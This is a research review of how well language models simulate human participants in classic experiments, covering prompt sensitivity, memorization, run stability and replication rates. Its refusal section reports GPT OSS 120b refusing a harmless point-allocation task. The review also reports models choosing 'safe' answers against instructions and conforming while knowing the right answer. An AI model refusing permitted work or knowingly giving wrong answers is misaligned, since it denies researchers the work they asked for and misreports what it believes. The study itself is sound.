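Rerunning a study with one thing changed shows what makes a simulated effect appear or disappear. In HumanStudy-Bench, Liu and colleagues varied the participant's description, the wording of the prompt and the randomness of the answers. Average scores mostly changed little, while individual effects changed in both directions. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) varied whether the prompt named the experiment, and one model's rate of conformity rose from 0% to 83.3%.

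### Adding a role, demographics or a life story

The four participant descriptions in HumanStudy-Bench build on one another. The first is blank, the second adds a role-play instruction, the third adds demographics, and the fourth adds a backstory. Liu and colleagues compared the same model on the same hypothesis before and after each addition. They averaged these changes over the ten models and gave every study equal weight.

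| What the description adds | Average change in PAS | 95% interval | Hypotheses up by more than 0.02 | Down by more than 0.02 | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play instruction | −0.017 | −0.049 to 0.012 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Demographics | +0.034 | −0.008 to 0.076 | 21 | 12 | 12 |
| Backstory | −0.007 | −0.059 to 0.032 | 15 | 11 | 19 |

Demographics look like the most useful addition. Eight of the ten models improved, and a test across models gives p = 0.010, which suggests that another model would probably also gain on these twelve studies. But the interval, which reflects how the gain might vary across other studies, includes zero, so the benefit is uncertain for someone planning a new experiment. Half of the gain only makes up for the drop that came with the role-play instruction. Compared with a blank description, demographics add 0.017, which isn't significant. The revision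 of the first paper had put that gain at 0.033, with p = 0.049.

Backstories raise the average scores of some models and lower those of others. Compared with a blank description, a backstory raised the average of GPT OSS 120b from 0.359 to 0.472 and that of GPT-5 Nano from 0.515 to 0.589. It lowered Gemini 3 Flash from 0.542 to 0.476, Gemma 4 from 0.489 to 0.442 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 0.440 to 0.394. Some of these patterns depend on the benchmark version. Adding a backstory to the demographics raised Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.053 in the revision but lowers it by 0.033 in the current version.

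The averages and counts don't show whether an effect shifts gradually or switches on and off. An average gain of 0.09 for a hypothesis could mean that all ten models gained 0.09, or that one went from 0.05 to 0.95 while the other nine stayed the same.

Some changes in the domain scores appear abrupt. In strategic interaction, adding a backstory to the demographics lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.45 to 0.20 and Gemma 4's from 0.50 to 0.24. GPT-5 Nano's score fell from 0.62 to 0.39 with the role-play instruction, then rose to 0.65 with demographics. Each domain has four studies, so one study going from complete success to complete failure would lower the domain score by 0.25. Several smaller changes could add up to the same drop, though, and because PAS saturates, even a modest change in an effect can look abrupt.

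### Temperature and wording

Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks words other than the most probable one. Repeated answers are nearly identical at a low temperature, so raising it might make them more varied. In the revision, Liu and colleagues tried five temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 with Gemma 4 and found no consistent benefit. With a backstory, PAS was highest at 0.3 (0.506) and lowest at 1.0 (0.426). The best temperature was also 0.3 with the role-play instruction, but 0.5 with a blank description and 0.1 with demographics.

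They concluded that the gap between simulated and human participants is structural and that more random sampling won't close it. That is a lot to conclude from one small model, and the scores don't show whether the answers became more varied as the temperature rose.

The overall scores also hide large changes in individual domains. With a blank description, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed Gemma 4's overall PAS only from 0.311 to 0.321, but its score in cognition fell from 0.35 to 0.11 and its score in strategic interaction rose from 0.21 to 0.45. The strategic score was unusually low at a temperature of 0.7 under all four descriptions, 0.11 to 0.20 below its value at 0.5. This dip could come from a problem in a single study's runs or from the log-odds averaging that the revision still used. A smooth effect of temperature is unlikely to produce a dip at only one setting.

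To test the effect of wording, Liu and colleagues wrote two paraphrases of the prompt with demographics, keeping the information the same. For instance, they replaced "You are participating in a psychology experiment" with a sentence saying that the participant had been recruited, and turned a bulleted list of attributes into running text. The table compares the range of scores across the three wordings with the range across the four participant descriptions, in percentage points of PAS.

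| Model and study | Range across three wordings | Range across four descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, anchoring | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Nemo, campus drinking | 6.0 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, anchoring | 1.3 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, campus drinking | 13.3 | 24.4 |

Rewording moved the score less than changing the description did in all four cases. But four scores usually have a wider range than three, by about 20% for normally distributed scores even when there is no real difference between them, so the first row is very weak evidence of a difference. In the last row, rewording moved the score more than half as far as changing the description did. The revision had called the effect of wording negligible, with a maximum of 8.8 points. That maximum was for DeepSeek V3.2 on anchoring, where the current version finds only 1.3 points, so it is still unclear which study is sensitive to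 wording.

In *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, a later paper on software for rerunning studies, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that the order of the options and the response format also change simulated behavior. They recommend interpreting any simulated answer together with the configuration that produced it.

### Can the model name the study?

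All twelve studies are famous, and their results appear in textbooks that models were probably trained on. A simulator might therefore reproduce an effect only because its training data described the result. In the revision, Liu and colleagues tested this on Knobe's side-effect study, which simulators reproduce well, and on the trust game, which they reproduce badly.

They first rewrote the materials in two ways. One version reworded the sentences but kept every name, number and answer option. The other replaced people, places and institutions with generic descriptions. Four models ran the original and both rewritten versions three times each, for 72 runs in total.

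| | Original | Reworded | Names removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-effect study | 0.968 | 0.924 | 0.916 |
| Trust game | 0.352 | 0.321 | 0.345 |

The largest change was 5.2 points, so the models weren't relying on exact wording. They could still have recognized the structure, because a story about an executive who ignores a side effect to make a profit is recognizable without its names.

Liu and colleagues therefore also asked two models, after giving them the materials, to identify the source.

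| | Side-effect study: runs that identified it | PAS | Trust game: runs that identified it | PAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 0.998 | 95% | 0.293 |
| GPT OSS 120b | 5% | 0.997 | 65% | 0.353 |

GPT OSS 120b almost never identified the side-effect study but reproduced it as well as DeepSeek V3.2, which always identified it. Both models usually identified the trust game but failed to reproduce it. Identifying a study is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reproducing it.

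This is good evidence against the simplest version of the memorization worry, but it comes from only four combinations of a model and a study. Naming a source is also a demanding test of exposure, because a model could have learned how people typically respond to the chairman from hundreds of discussions without being able to connect the story to Knobe. Both models score almost 1 on the side-effect study, so PAS can't show whether recognition helped DeepSeek V3.2.

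The revision adds that memorization would inflate scores, yet the average score is low. The low average is weak evidence against memorization, which could still account for the minority of effects that simulators do reproduce. The revision's statement that "models overwhelmingly recognize these studies" also fits badly with the 5% for GPT OSS 120b.

A larger test gave a similar result. In *CogGym*, a collection of experiments on commonsense reasoning, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models the anonymized materials of 175 experiments and asked for the title of the paper each came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 29 titles exactly right, Gemini 3 Flash 18 and Claude Opus 4.7 five. The correlations between how close a model's guessed titles were to the real ones and how well its average answers tracked the human averages were 0.11, 0.12 and 0.10, none significant. Even if a correlation of that size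 were real, recognition would explain only about 1% of the variation in fit between experiments.

### Naming the experiment in the prompt

To study memorization, Bose's benchmark, PsyAgentBench, names the experiment in half of its prompts instead of asking the model whether it recognizes it. For example, a prompt might say that the model is a participant in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. The other half present the same task as routine work, with no psychological vocabulary.

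Bose crossed this with a change of content. Each task has a familiar textbook version and an invented version with the same structure but new material. For instance, invented commodities replace well-known quantities, and a fictional logistics failure replaces the disease outbreak. If a model only repeats a result from its training data, the effect should shrink when the content is new. The third factor is personality, where the model is given no persona, an agreeable one or a disagreeable one. That makes twelve combinations per experiment, each with 20 repetitions of 8 to 12 items. The released data contain 41,904 trials from seven experiments, two of which Bose left out of the main results because the tasks didn't work with language models.

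The table shows the results for GPT OSS 120b without a persona. Conformity is the share of critical trials on which the participant goes along with a wrong majority. The anchoring index is 0 if a suggested number has no influence on an estimate and 1 if the estimate changes by as much as the suggested number does. Framing and sunk cost are differences in percentage points between the answers to two versions of a question.

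| Effect | People | Familiar, unnamed | Familiar, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 37% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Anchoring index | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Framing | 50 | 2 | 62 | 2 | 79 |
| Sunk cost | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the conformity experiment, five scripted participants give the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the model answers. GPT OSS 120b never conformed when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model conformed on 83.3% of trials, more than twice the human rate. It wrote the correct answer in its explanations and then wrote that it was following the group, so it hadn't misjudged the lines. Naming the experiment had little or no effect on the two Llama models. Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 0% and Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.4%.

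With the label, the invented version of the task, which uses strings of symbols instead of lines, gave a rate of 39.2%, close to the human rate of 37%. A researcher who had run only this condition would have reported an excellent replication and missed that the effect disappears when the label is removed.

Conformity in GPT OSS 120b therefore switches on, but once present it ranged from 39.2% to 96.7%, depending on the content and the persona. The design can't show what happens between "off" and "on", because each prompt either names the experiment or doesn't. A graded series of prompts could show this by presenting the task as routine, then as a psychology study, then as a study of group influence, and finally as the Asch experiment by name. The role-play instruction in HumanStudy-Bench resembles the second step, because it mentions a psychology experiment without saying which. It raised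 the average PAS of GPT OSS 120b only from 0.359 to 0.397, but that benchmark has no conformity task, so the results can't be compared directly.

### Effects that ignore the label

Anchoring depended on the content of the question rather than on the label. For a familiar quantity, the model gave the answer it had learned and the suggested number had no influence, but for an invented quantity it mostly repeated the suggested number. People fall in between because they often know something about a quantity without knowing it exactly. When the experiment was not named, the model's two results averaged 0.48, close to the human 0.49, although the model did not show intermediate anchoring in either condition.

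Bose points out that repeating the suggested number may not be a bias, since that number is the only information the prompt gives about an invented quantity. He hasn't yet run questions on which the model has partial knowledge, which would show whether it ever relies on an anchor partially, as people do.

Like conformity, the framing effect appeared only with the label. Without it, the model nearly always chose the certain option under both wordings, as most HumanStudy-Bench configurations did. With the label, it chose the certain option 99.4% of the time under the gain wording and 37.5% under the loss wording. This 62-point gap grew to 79 points with invented content, which is evidence against simple recall of the textbook percentages. The model could still have learned the general idea that a framing experiment is supposed to show a reversal. There was only one scenario of each kind, so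 the difference between the two gaps could also come from the particular stories.

The sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of what one has already invested, was exactly zero in nine of the twelve combinations and at most 1.9 points in the other three. One possible reason is that Bose states outright in the materials that the project has poor prospects and that abandoning it is more cost-effective. People might also show a smaller effect with these materials, since the human figure of 35 points comes from earlier studies that used different ones. But Bose cites a separate study of eight models that also found weak or negligible sunk cost effects, which makes it less likely that his wording is the whole explanation.

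### Refusals in the minimal-groups experiment

The fifth experiment asked the model to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups. GPT OSS 120b often refused, saying that it was sorry but couldn't comply.

| Persona | Familiar, unnamed | Familiar, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 23.8% | 19.4% | 10.0% |
| Agreeable | 0% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
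| Disagreeable | 3.1% | 1.9% | 4.4% | 3.8% |

Naming the experiment increased refusals when the groups had real-sounding names and were based on a preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but decreased them when the groups had nonsense names and were assigned by coin toss. Bose suggests that, with the nonsense names, the label made it clear that the task was harmless. Both personas he tested cut refusals sharply, but it is unclear whether other personas would do the same.

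Refusals make the remaining answers hard to compare. In the named conditions with familiar groups, the model favored its own group by 22% to 25% of the points when it had no persona or an agreeable one, compared with about 35% for people. But the figure without a persona leaves out nearly a quarter of the trials, because the model refused them. If the model had split the points equally on those trials, a 22% advantage on the rest would be 17% overall. Nobody knows how it would have split them, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

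Bose's software at first counted the refusals as unreadable answers, because it searched for phrases with straight apostrophes and the model wrote curly ones. A benchmark that discards unreadable answers could lose refusals in the same way without anyone noticing.

### One sentence of personality

Each persona in PsyAgentBench is a single sentence. The agreeable one describes someone who is "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly", and the disagreeable one describes someone who is skeptical and comfortable disagreeing with others.

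When the experiment was named, the agreeable persona raised conformity in Llama 3.3 70B from 0.4% to 46.2% on the familiar task but only to 3.8% on the invented one. One would expect this gap if the model were recalling the specific experiment. But Llama models also made more mistakes on the invented task when answering alone, so the two tasks aren't equally hard for them. In GPT OSS 120b, the same persona produced conformity of 96.7% on the familiar task and 85.8% on the invented one. The disagreeable persona eliminated conformity in all three models.

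In the framing experiment, the disagreeable persona reversed the effect when the prompt named the experiment, to −32 points with familiar content and −46 points with invented content. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, the effect with familiar content was 4 points, close to the 2 points without a persona. These similar effects hide a large change in the answers, because the share choosing the certain option fell from nearly 100% without the persona to about 50% with it, under both wordings.

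In one of the two excluded experiments, a single sentence had an even clearer effect. A scripted partner either did or didn't do the model a favor, then asked for a demanding one. Whether or not it had received a favor, the model always agreed when given the agreeable persona and almost never did when given the disagreeable one, so the experiment was measuring the persona instead of reciprocity.

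These effects are far larger than the average changes from personas in HumanStudy-Bench, probably in large part because of what the descriptions contain. In a conformity experiment, "values group harmony" is close to an instruction to conform, so Bose treats his results as effects of an instruction and doesn't claim that the model is simulating a personality trait. Liu and colleagues' software wrote the backstories without reference to the experiments, and reviewers checked them for hints about the answers. Knowing that a landscape architect plays golf on Sundays, for example, does little to predict whether he would prefer a guaranteed outcome.

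### A profile in place of a single score

Bose had planned to give each experiment one replication score, based on whether the effect had the right direction and whether its size fell within a fixed tolerance of the human result. He dropped the score after seeing the data, because a tolerance wide enough to be fair to five such different effects was too wide to separate good matches from bad ones. A single score also hid the main finding, that the effects appear under different conditions. Framing would count as a failure without the label and as a slightly exaggerated success with it, and a reader couldn't learn from either result, or from their average, that the effect depends on the label.

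Bose instead reports a profile for each effect, giving its direction, its size relative to the human one, and how it changes with the label, the content and the persona. A profile is more useful than a score for planning a study because it shows which features of the prompt the result depends on. But changing the outcome measure after seeing the results leaves more room for interpretation. Bose released the original plan, including the abandoned score, so that readers can check what changed. A profile also requires many conditions per experiment and can't be used to rank simulators in a single order.

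Bose tested four of the five effects only on GPT OSS 120b, so the contrasts between conformity, anchoring, framing, sunk cost and minimal groups mostly describe one model, as he acknowledges. The choice of model matters, because if he had tested only the two Llama models without personas, he would have concluded that naming an experiment has no effect.

### Knowing a study and being told its name

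Liu and colleagues found that recognizing a study was unrelated to reproducing it, while Bose found effects that appear only when the prompt names the study. Both can be true because Liu and colleagues tested what a model could name when questioned afterwards, whereas Bose gave the model the name before it answered.

A model can have information about an experiment without using it. When given the trust game as an ordinary task, it may simply choose how much money to send, even if it could identify the game on request. Naming the experiment changes the task, since a model given the label "Asch conformity experiment" may treat the task as acting out the known result. The word "conformity" alone might be enough of a hint. But this explanation is incomplete, because naming the experiment produced no sunk cost effect, barely changed anchoring, and didn't change the Llama models' responses at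 all.

The effects also differ in how much they depend on the prompt. Most people who read the chairman story judge the harm intentional, and a model can learn that kind of judgment from ordinary writing about blame. Conforming means giving a plainly wrong answer, which a model trained to be accurate is unlikely to do without a cue in the prompt. This would explain why GPT OSS 120b reproduced the side-effect study without recognizing it but conformed only when the prompt included the label.

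Bose proposes giving a task the wrong label, such as calling a conformity task a study of anchoring. If the model still conformed, it would have to be identifying the experiment from the task itself, but if it stopped, that would mean its conformity had depended on the name. Researchers could also run the trust game with its name in the prompt and see whether the score of 0.35 rises, or measure recognition and behavior in the same simulated participant. The software in *Executable Human Study Programs* lets researchers ask a question without adding it to the participant's memory, so asking whether the task seems familiar wouldn't influence later answers.

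People seem to react less to such information. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) describes experiments by Mummolo and Peterson, with more than 12,000 participants in all, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the treatment effects. Those experiments differed from the conformity experiment, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that GPT OSS 120b differs from human subjects in responding strongly to the label.

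In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023), Gui and Toubia argue that prompts should state which treatment the researcher randomized and what values it could have taken, because leaving this out makes the prompt ambiguous. Their proposal is compatible with Bose's results if the prompt explains the design without naming the effect. For example, a prompt can say that a price was drawn at random from a certain range without revealing how people respond to prices, but mentioning "anchoring bias" comes close to stating the expected result.

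### Predicting which effects will appear

So far, nobody has shown that they can predict which effects a simulator will reproduce. Models tend to reproduce main effects more often than interactions, and *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* describes results as sensitive to socially charged subjects such as race and gender. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, found that simulated participants matched the direction of human effects in three foreign-policy experiments, but how closely varied with the task and with how the advisers were organized. They recommend using simulation to choose which treatments to test on people, a cautious use that still requires some idea of when to trust it.

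The topic of an experiment is a poor guide to whether a model will match people's responses. Wu and colleagues found that the same model could match people almost perfectly on one experiment and barely at all on another in the same area, sometimes from the same paper. They suggest that details of the design would predict success better, but they haven't tested this.

Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they match people. In *CogGym*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to succeed and fail on the same experiments, so when they agree on a new one, they may be making the same mistake. In one task, participants saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 from an unknown program and judged whether 41 was likely to come next. Only 2 of 11 people thought so. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 each answered yes in all ten runs, because all the numbers are odd.

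For some effects, researchers can at least predict how the simulator will respond. For example, Bose's results suggest that an anchor won't change a model's estimate of a quantity if the model already gives the same estimate every time. But predicting the result saves little, because the simulation costs so little to run. It is harder to know whether people would respond in the same way.

An effect that appears only under one label or persona deserves suspicion, but an effect that survives changes to the prompt can also be wrong. When researchers reworded or relabeled the side-effect study, the trust game and the sunk cost study, each gave much the same result as before, but only the side-effect study matched people.

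## Repeated runs: whether an effect is missed every time

A score near 0 from one run doesn't show whether the simulator would miss the effect again. A simulator might always reproduce some effects and never others, or it might reproduce each effect on some runs and miss it on others. Both patterns produce the same cluster of scores near 0 and 1 in a single run. Liu and colleagues scored each configuration on one run, so nobody can yet tell the two patterns apart directly, but their standard errors suggest that most misses would recur.

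### Two patterns with the same scores

With several runs of every test, a researcher can split the variance of the scores into two parts:

total variance = variance of the tests' average scores + average variance between runs of the same test

In an invented example, three simulators take the same ten tests many times. Every score is either 0.95 (a match with people) or 0.05 (a miss). Each simulator matches people half of the time overall, so all three have an average of 0.50 and a total variance of 0.20.

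| Simulator | Runs that match, tests 1–5 | Runs that match, tests 6–10 | Variance between tests | Variance between runs | Chance that a second run gives the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 100% | 0% | 0.20 | 0 | 100% |
| Partly stable | 80% | 20% | 0.07 | 0.13 | 68% |
| Unstable | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.20 | 50% |

When a researcher runs a new experiment with the stable simulator, every run gives the same result, so repeating it can't show whether that result is right. The researcher can judge that only from the simulator's record on similar experiments. With the unstable simulator, the result of a single run depends on chance, but the researcher can discover this without any human data by running the simulation again and seeing the result change.

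Repeating a run reduces the role of chance but doesn't correct the simulator's consistent errors. Taking the majority result of five runs of the partly stable simulator raises its chance of matching people from 80% to 94% on tests 1–5 but lowers it from 20% to 6% on tests 6–10. The average over all ten tests stays at 50%. Five runs that agree are good evidence of what the simulator does, but all five may differ from what people do.

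Some variation between runs is unavoidable because each run generates new answers. If a simulator's underlying effect is a Cohen's d of 0.8 and each group has 20 participants, a run one standard error low scores about 0.34 and a run one standard error high scores about 0.98 (using the approximate formula and treating the human effect as certain). With 150 participants per group and an underlying d of 0.24, about 17% of runs would score below 0.1 and 13% above 0.9. The corresponding shares in HumanStudy-Bench are 31% and 25%, so if all its tests were like this one, random variation in the answers would explain only part of the polarization.

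### What the published standard errors measure

Liu and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of each score by resampling. For each study, their software draws 200 new samples from the answers that the simulated participants have already given, and recalculates PAS for each sample. The standard deviation of those 200 scores is the study's standard error. The error of the overall average then follows from the twelve studies:

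standard error of the average = (1/12) × √(sum of the squared standard errors of the studies)

For the 40 configurations, the result ranges from 0.003 to 0.033, with a median of 0.013.

These small standard errors are indirect evidence that most results are stable. If every hypothesis had only one test, and its result flipped at random between 0.05 and 0.95, the overall average would have a standard error of about 0.08. With four independent tests per hypothesis, the standard error would be about 0.04, which is higher than all 40 published standard errors.

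The average score can have a small standard error even when one study is unstable. For GPT OSS 20b with demographics, the average's standard error of 0.033 could come entirely from one study with a standard error of 0.40. That is close to the maximum of 0.5 for a score between 0 and 1, so the study could be switching between success and failure. For Qwen3 Next 80b with a blank description, the average's standard error is 0.004, so no single study can have a standard error above 0.05.

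Resampling also can't reveal anything that all the answers in a run have in common. In the beauty contest, participants see the results of each round before guessing again, so an unusual first round could change the rest of the session, and every resample comes from that same session. The software also resamples individual answers instead of whole participants, which ignores the links between one participant's answers. If all 39 participants in a group say no, every resample will contain only no answers, although a new run might include a yes. In the revision of the first paper, Liu and colleagues stated that testing a configuration again would barely change its score, but they reported no reruns to support this.

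These errors also don't describe what would happen with other studies. To estimate that, Liu and colleagues resampled the studies themselves, so that some of the twelve counted twice or more and others dropped out. Adding demographics produced an average gain of 0.034. Combining the published standard errors of the 20 configurations involved gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.020 to 0.048, so the gain would probably reappear if someone reran the same twelve studies. Resampling studies gives an interval three times as wide, which includes zero. The interval for the ten-model mixture's lead over the average single model is even wider, spanning 0.15.

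### Partial evidence from HumanStudy-Bench

The revision may contain a partial rerun, because its main ranking and its temperature experiment both include Gemma 4 at a temperature of 1.0 with all four participant descriptions.

| Description | PAS in the main ranking | PAS in the temperature experiment | Difference | Standard error in the main ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.352 | 0.321 | −0.030 | 0.003 |
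| Role-play | 0.349 | 0.353 | +0.003 | 0.007 |
| Demographics | 0.375 | 0.395 | +0.020 | 0.009 |
| Backstory | 0.387 | 0.426 | +0.039 | 0.008 |

Two independent runs with a standard error of 0.003 should typically differ by about 0.004, but the scores with a blank description differ by 0.030. If these were separate runs, the published errors would be much too small. They probably weren't entirely separate, because the scores in cognition are identical to two decimals under all four descriptions, which would be very unlikely in separate runs. The differences in the other two domains could come from new runs or from a change in scoring, and Liu and colleagues don't explain them.

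When they reworded two studies as a control, they ran each combination of model, study and wording three times but published only averages over four models. The original side-effect study averaged 0.968 over twelve runs. Eleven perfect runs and one score of 0 would average only 0.917, so none of the twelve can have missed the effect completely. The trust game's average of 0.352 could come from twelve similar runs or from a mixture of good and bad ones.

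Variation between runs could also explain some of the disagreement between configurations on tests with middling average scores. With one run per configuration, a test's average and variance would be about the same if all 40 configurations reproduced an effect on a random half of their runs as if 20 always reproduced it and 20 never did, so a researcher can't tell whether the configurations differ.

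### Agents that reanalyze published data

Repeated runs are easier to find in research on AI agents that reanalyze real human data. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 economics and political science papers, but not the results or code. The agents wrote their own code and filled in blank copies of the published tables. Software then graded each number from A (within 2% of the published value) to E (at least 60% off, or the wrong sign), gave missing numbers an F, and averaged the grades by table and by paper.

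Many of these scores fall between full agreement and none. The best agent by this measure got an A or B on about 60% of tables, but no agent got an A on more than about a quarter, so at least a third of the best agent's tables were close but imperfect matches. Averaging creates some of the middle grades, since a table with half its numbers exact and half badly wrong gets a C. Individual coefficients match closely more often. The strongest agents reproduced over 40% of them exactly after rounding, and the best agent got more than 80% within 1.96 standard errors of the original estimate, using the original standard errors.

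To measure stability, Kohler and colleagues ran 20 of the papers three times each with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. More than 80% of tables stayed within one grade across the three runs. But between two runs of the same agent, the same coefficient differed by more than 1.96 original standard errors in 25% to 32% of cases, so a table's grade can stay stable even when its coefficients change substantially. The grade comparison also excludes Fs, so it leaves out tables that an agent produced in one run but not in another.

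Grades vary mostly from paper to paper. Across 333 runs by seven agents, the identity of the paper and the amount of text the agent generated together account for 70% of the variance in paper grades. (With 48 papers, identity would account for about 14% by chance.) Adding the agent's identity raises this to 77%. The remaining 23% includes both luck and differences in how well particular papers suit particular agents, so this analysis doesn't isolate the variation between runs.

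In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found a much sharper split between runs. They asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 coefficients from a 2014 article on immigration and support for social policy. When Codex had the methods and the published results but not the code, it matched an average of 39.4% of the coefficients exactly. Two of five runs matched at least 95.8% and the others were near zero, so no run was close to the average. The methods section gives ten runs per condition instead of five, so the exact share of successful runs is uncertain. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the successful runs recovered the original software's estimation routine and rounding, while the others used a different but internally consistent method in Python.

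The strict scoring rule contributes to this split. An exact match required the same significance marker and the same odds ratio and z-score to three decimals. Agents given only the methods achieved this for about 1% of coefficients or fewer. When the same reproductions were scored only on sign and significance, Claude Code was right on 68.6% of coefficients and Codex on 77.8%.

In a separate experiment, the agents received the data and designed their own tests of whether immigration reduces support for social policy. With the same prompt each time, Claude Code concluded that it does in 2 of 20 runs, and Codex in 3 of 20. A researcher who ran either agent only once would have had a 10% to 15% chance of getting that conclusion. Human analysts varied about as much, with 8 of 72 research teams supporting the hypothesis using the same data.

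These findings apply only loosely to simulated participants. A reanalysis depends on a few decisions that affect many numbers at once. In the 2014 article's data, for example, the agents had to guess how the original researchers had treated 999,996, the code for an unstated income. A run with simulated participants instead combines dozens or hundreds of separate answers, so one odd answer usually matters little. Every reanalysis run also uses the same human data, so the participants don't vary between runs.

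For simulated participants, an all-or-nothing split between runs would probably require something that affects every answer in a run. The order of the options could do this, since it determined nearly all of GPT-3.5's political answers. An unannounced model update could too.

### How many runs would settle the question

Two complete runs of HumanStudy-Bench would give a first estimate of the share of variance that lies between tests. The estimate is the correlation, across tests, between a configuration's scores on the two runs. In the invented example, it would be 1 for the stable simulator, 0.36 for the partly stable one and 0 for the unstable one. With 45 independent tests, a measured correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval of about 0.24 to 0.69. That interval is too wide to conclude much about one configuration, but pooling all 40 configurations would narrow it.

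Identifying which effects a simulator always misses takes more runs. If it misses an effect in three runs out of three, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%. That upper limit falls to 26% after ten misses in ten runs and to 14% after 20 in 20. Ten runs may also be too few to measure consistency well. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran AI agents ten times on each of 19 office tasks and found that consistency scores from the two halves of the runs correlated at only 0.66.

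Twenty runs per configuration would be a reasonable target. That would be enough to distinguish effects that a simulator almost always reproduces from those it reproduces half the time, but not to detect small differences in success rates. For example, when Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code that it believed immigration reduces support for social policy, its supporting verdicts rose from 2 to 5 out of 20, which could easily be chance. At the prices Liu and colleagues report, one run of all 40 configurations costs about $89, so 20 runs would cost about $1,800.

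The report should list, for each test and configuration, how many runs scored below 0.1, above 0.9 and in between. It should also give the effect size from every run, because PAS saturates. Researchers who split the variance with only a few runs need to correct for luck in the tests' averages:

variance between tests = variance of the tests' observed averages − (variance between runs / number of runs)

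Without this correction, an estimate from three runs of the unstable simulator would attribute about a third of its variance to differences between tests, when the true share is zero.

The runs would also show whether resampling gives the right standard errors. If scores vary more between runs than resampling predicts, something must be affecting many answers in the same run. To find out what, researchers would need to record the date and model version of each run and keep the version fixed. Keeping the version fixed isn't always possible, and Liu and colleagues had to use Grok 4.3 for the trust game with backstories because Grok 4.1 Fast was no longer available.

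## Large collections of experiments and the simulator that never responds

Two projects much larger than HumanStudy-Bench give a more favorable picture of simulated participants. Cui and colleagues found that three models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in 156 experiments. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* that GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments correlated strongly with the real results. Neither the percentages nor the correlation shows how agreement varies from effect to effect, and both depend on how many of the effects are large, small or absent in people.

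### 156 experiments in psychology and management

In the experiments that Cui and colleagues reran, participants read about an imagined situation and say how they would respond. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, team leader Li Ning chose this format because even human respondents don't need personal experience of the situation. The experiments were published in five leading journals over the past decade. Hullman and colleagues describe the selection as random, so the collection should be more typical of published research than twelve textbook effects. The team reran nearly 700 tests of main effects and over 160 tests of interactions with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 as simulated participants.

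The models did worse on interactions and on experiments about race, gender and ethics. The Tsinghua University team reports that they tended to choose ethically "safe" answers even when told to ignore social norms. When a model misunderstood a concept or gave identical answers across runs, the team added explanations and constraints to the materials to imitate a varied population. That is reasonable in a pilot study, but it means the replication rate partly measures the work that went into the materials.

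A replication rate counts each effect as either a success or a failure, so a rate of 77% could come from a simulator that gets most effects almost exactly right or from one that exaggerates them all. Here, the simulated effects were two to three times as large as the human ones in Fisher's Z, a rescaled correlation between the treatment and the answer.

The high rate of significant results where people had shown none (68% to 83%) is more worrying. A researcher who pilots a new study wants to know how far a significant simulated result should raise the chance that people will show the effect too. By Bayes' rule, this depends on a ratio:

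P(simulated result significant | human result significant) / P(simulated result significant | human result not significant)

Based on the published ranges, the ratio is between 0.73/0.83 = 0.88 and 0.81/0.68 = 1.19. A researcher who began with a 50% expectation would end up between 47% and 54%, a change hardly large enough to justify running a simulation.

That calculation is too harsh in one respect, because Cui and colleagues required a replication to match the human direction, while a significant result for an originally null effect could go either way. If half of those results went against the original researchers' prediction, a significant result in the predicted direction would have a ratio of about 2 and would raise the expectation from 50% to about 67%, which is still weak evidence.

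Some of the null results may also come from real but small effects. Suppose the true effect in people is a Cohen's d of 0.1 and the experiment has 100 people per group. The typical t statistic is then 0.7, and the researchers will usually report a null result. A simulator that triples the effect to 0.3 will typically get a t of 2.1, which is just significant. This result would count as a false positive even though its direction is correct. Li Ning's own explanation, that simulated answers vary too little within groups, fits this case.

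### GPT-4 and 70 survey experiments

Ashokkumar and colleagues collected preregistered experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical respondent, the message or other treatment, and the survey question, and asked it to estimate how that person would answer. They then averaged the estimates in each condition and took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect.

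*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for experiments not published or posted by the end of GPT-4's training data, so the model can't simply have memorized the results. In a second collection of 15 megastudies (very large experiments that compare many treatments at once), the correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

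GPT-4 exaggerated the effects by a factor of around two, according to Bickley, an outside researcher at Queensland University of Technology. This exaggeration doesn't lower a correlation.

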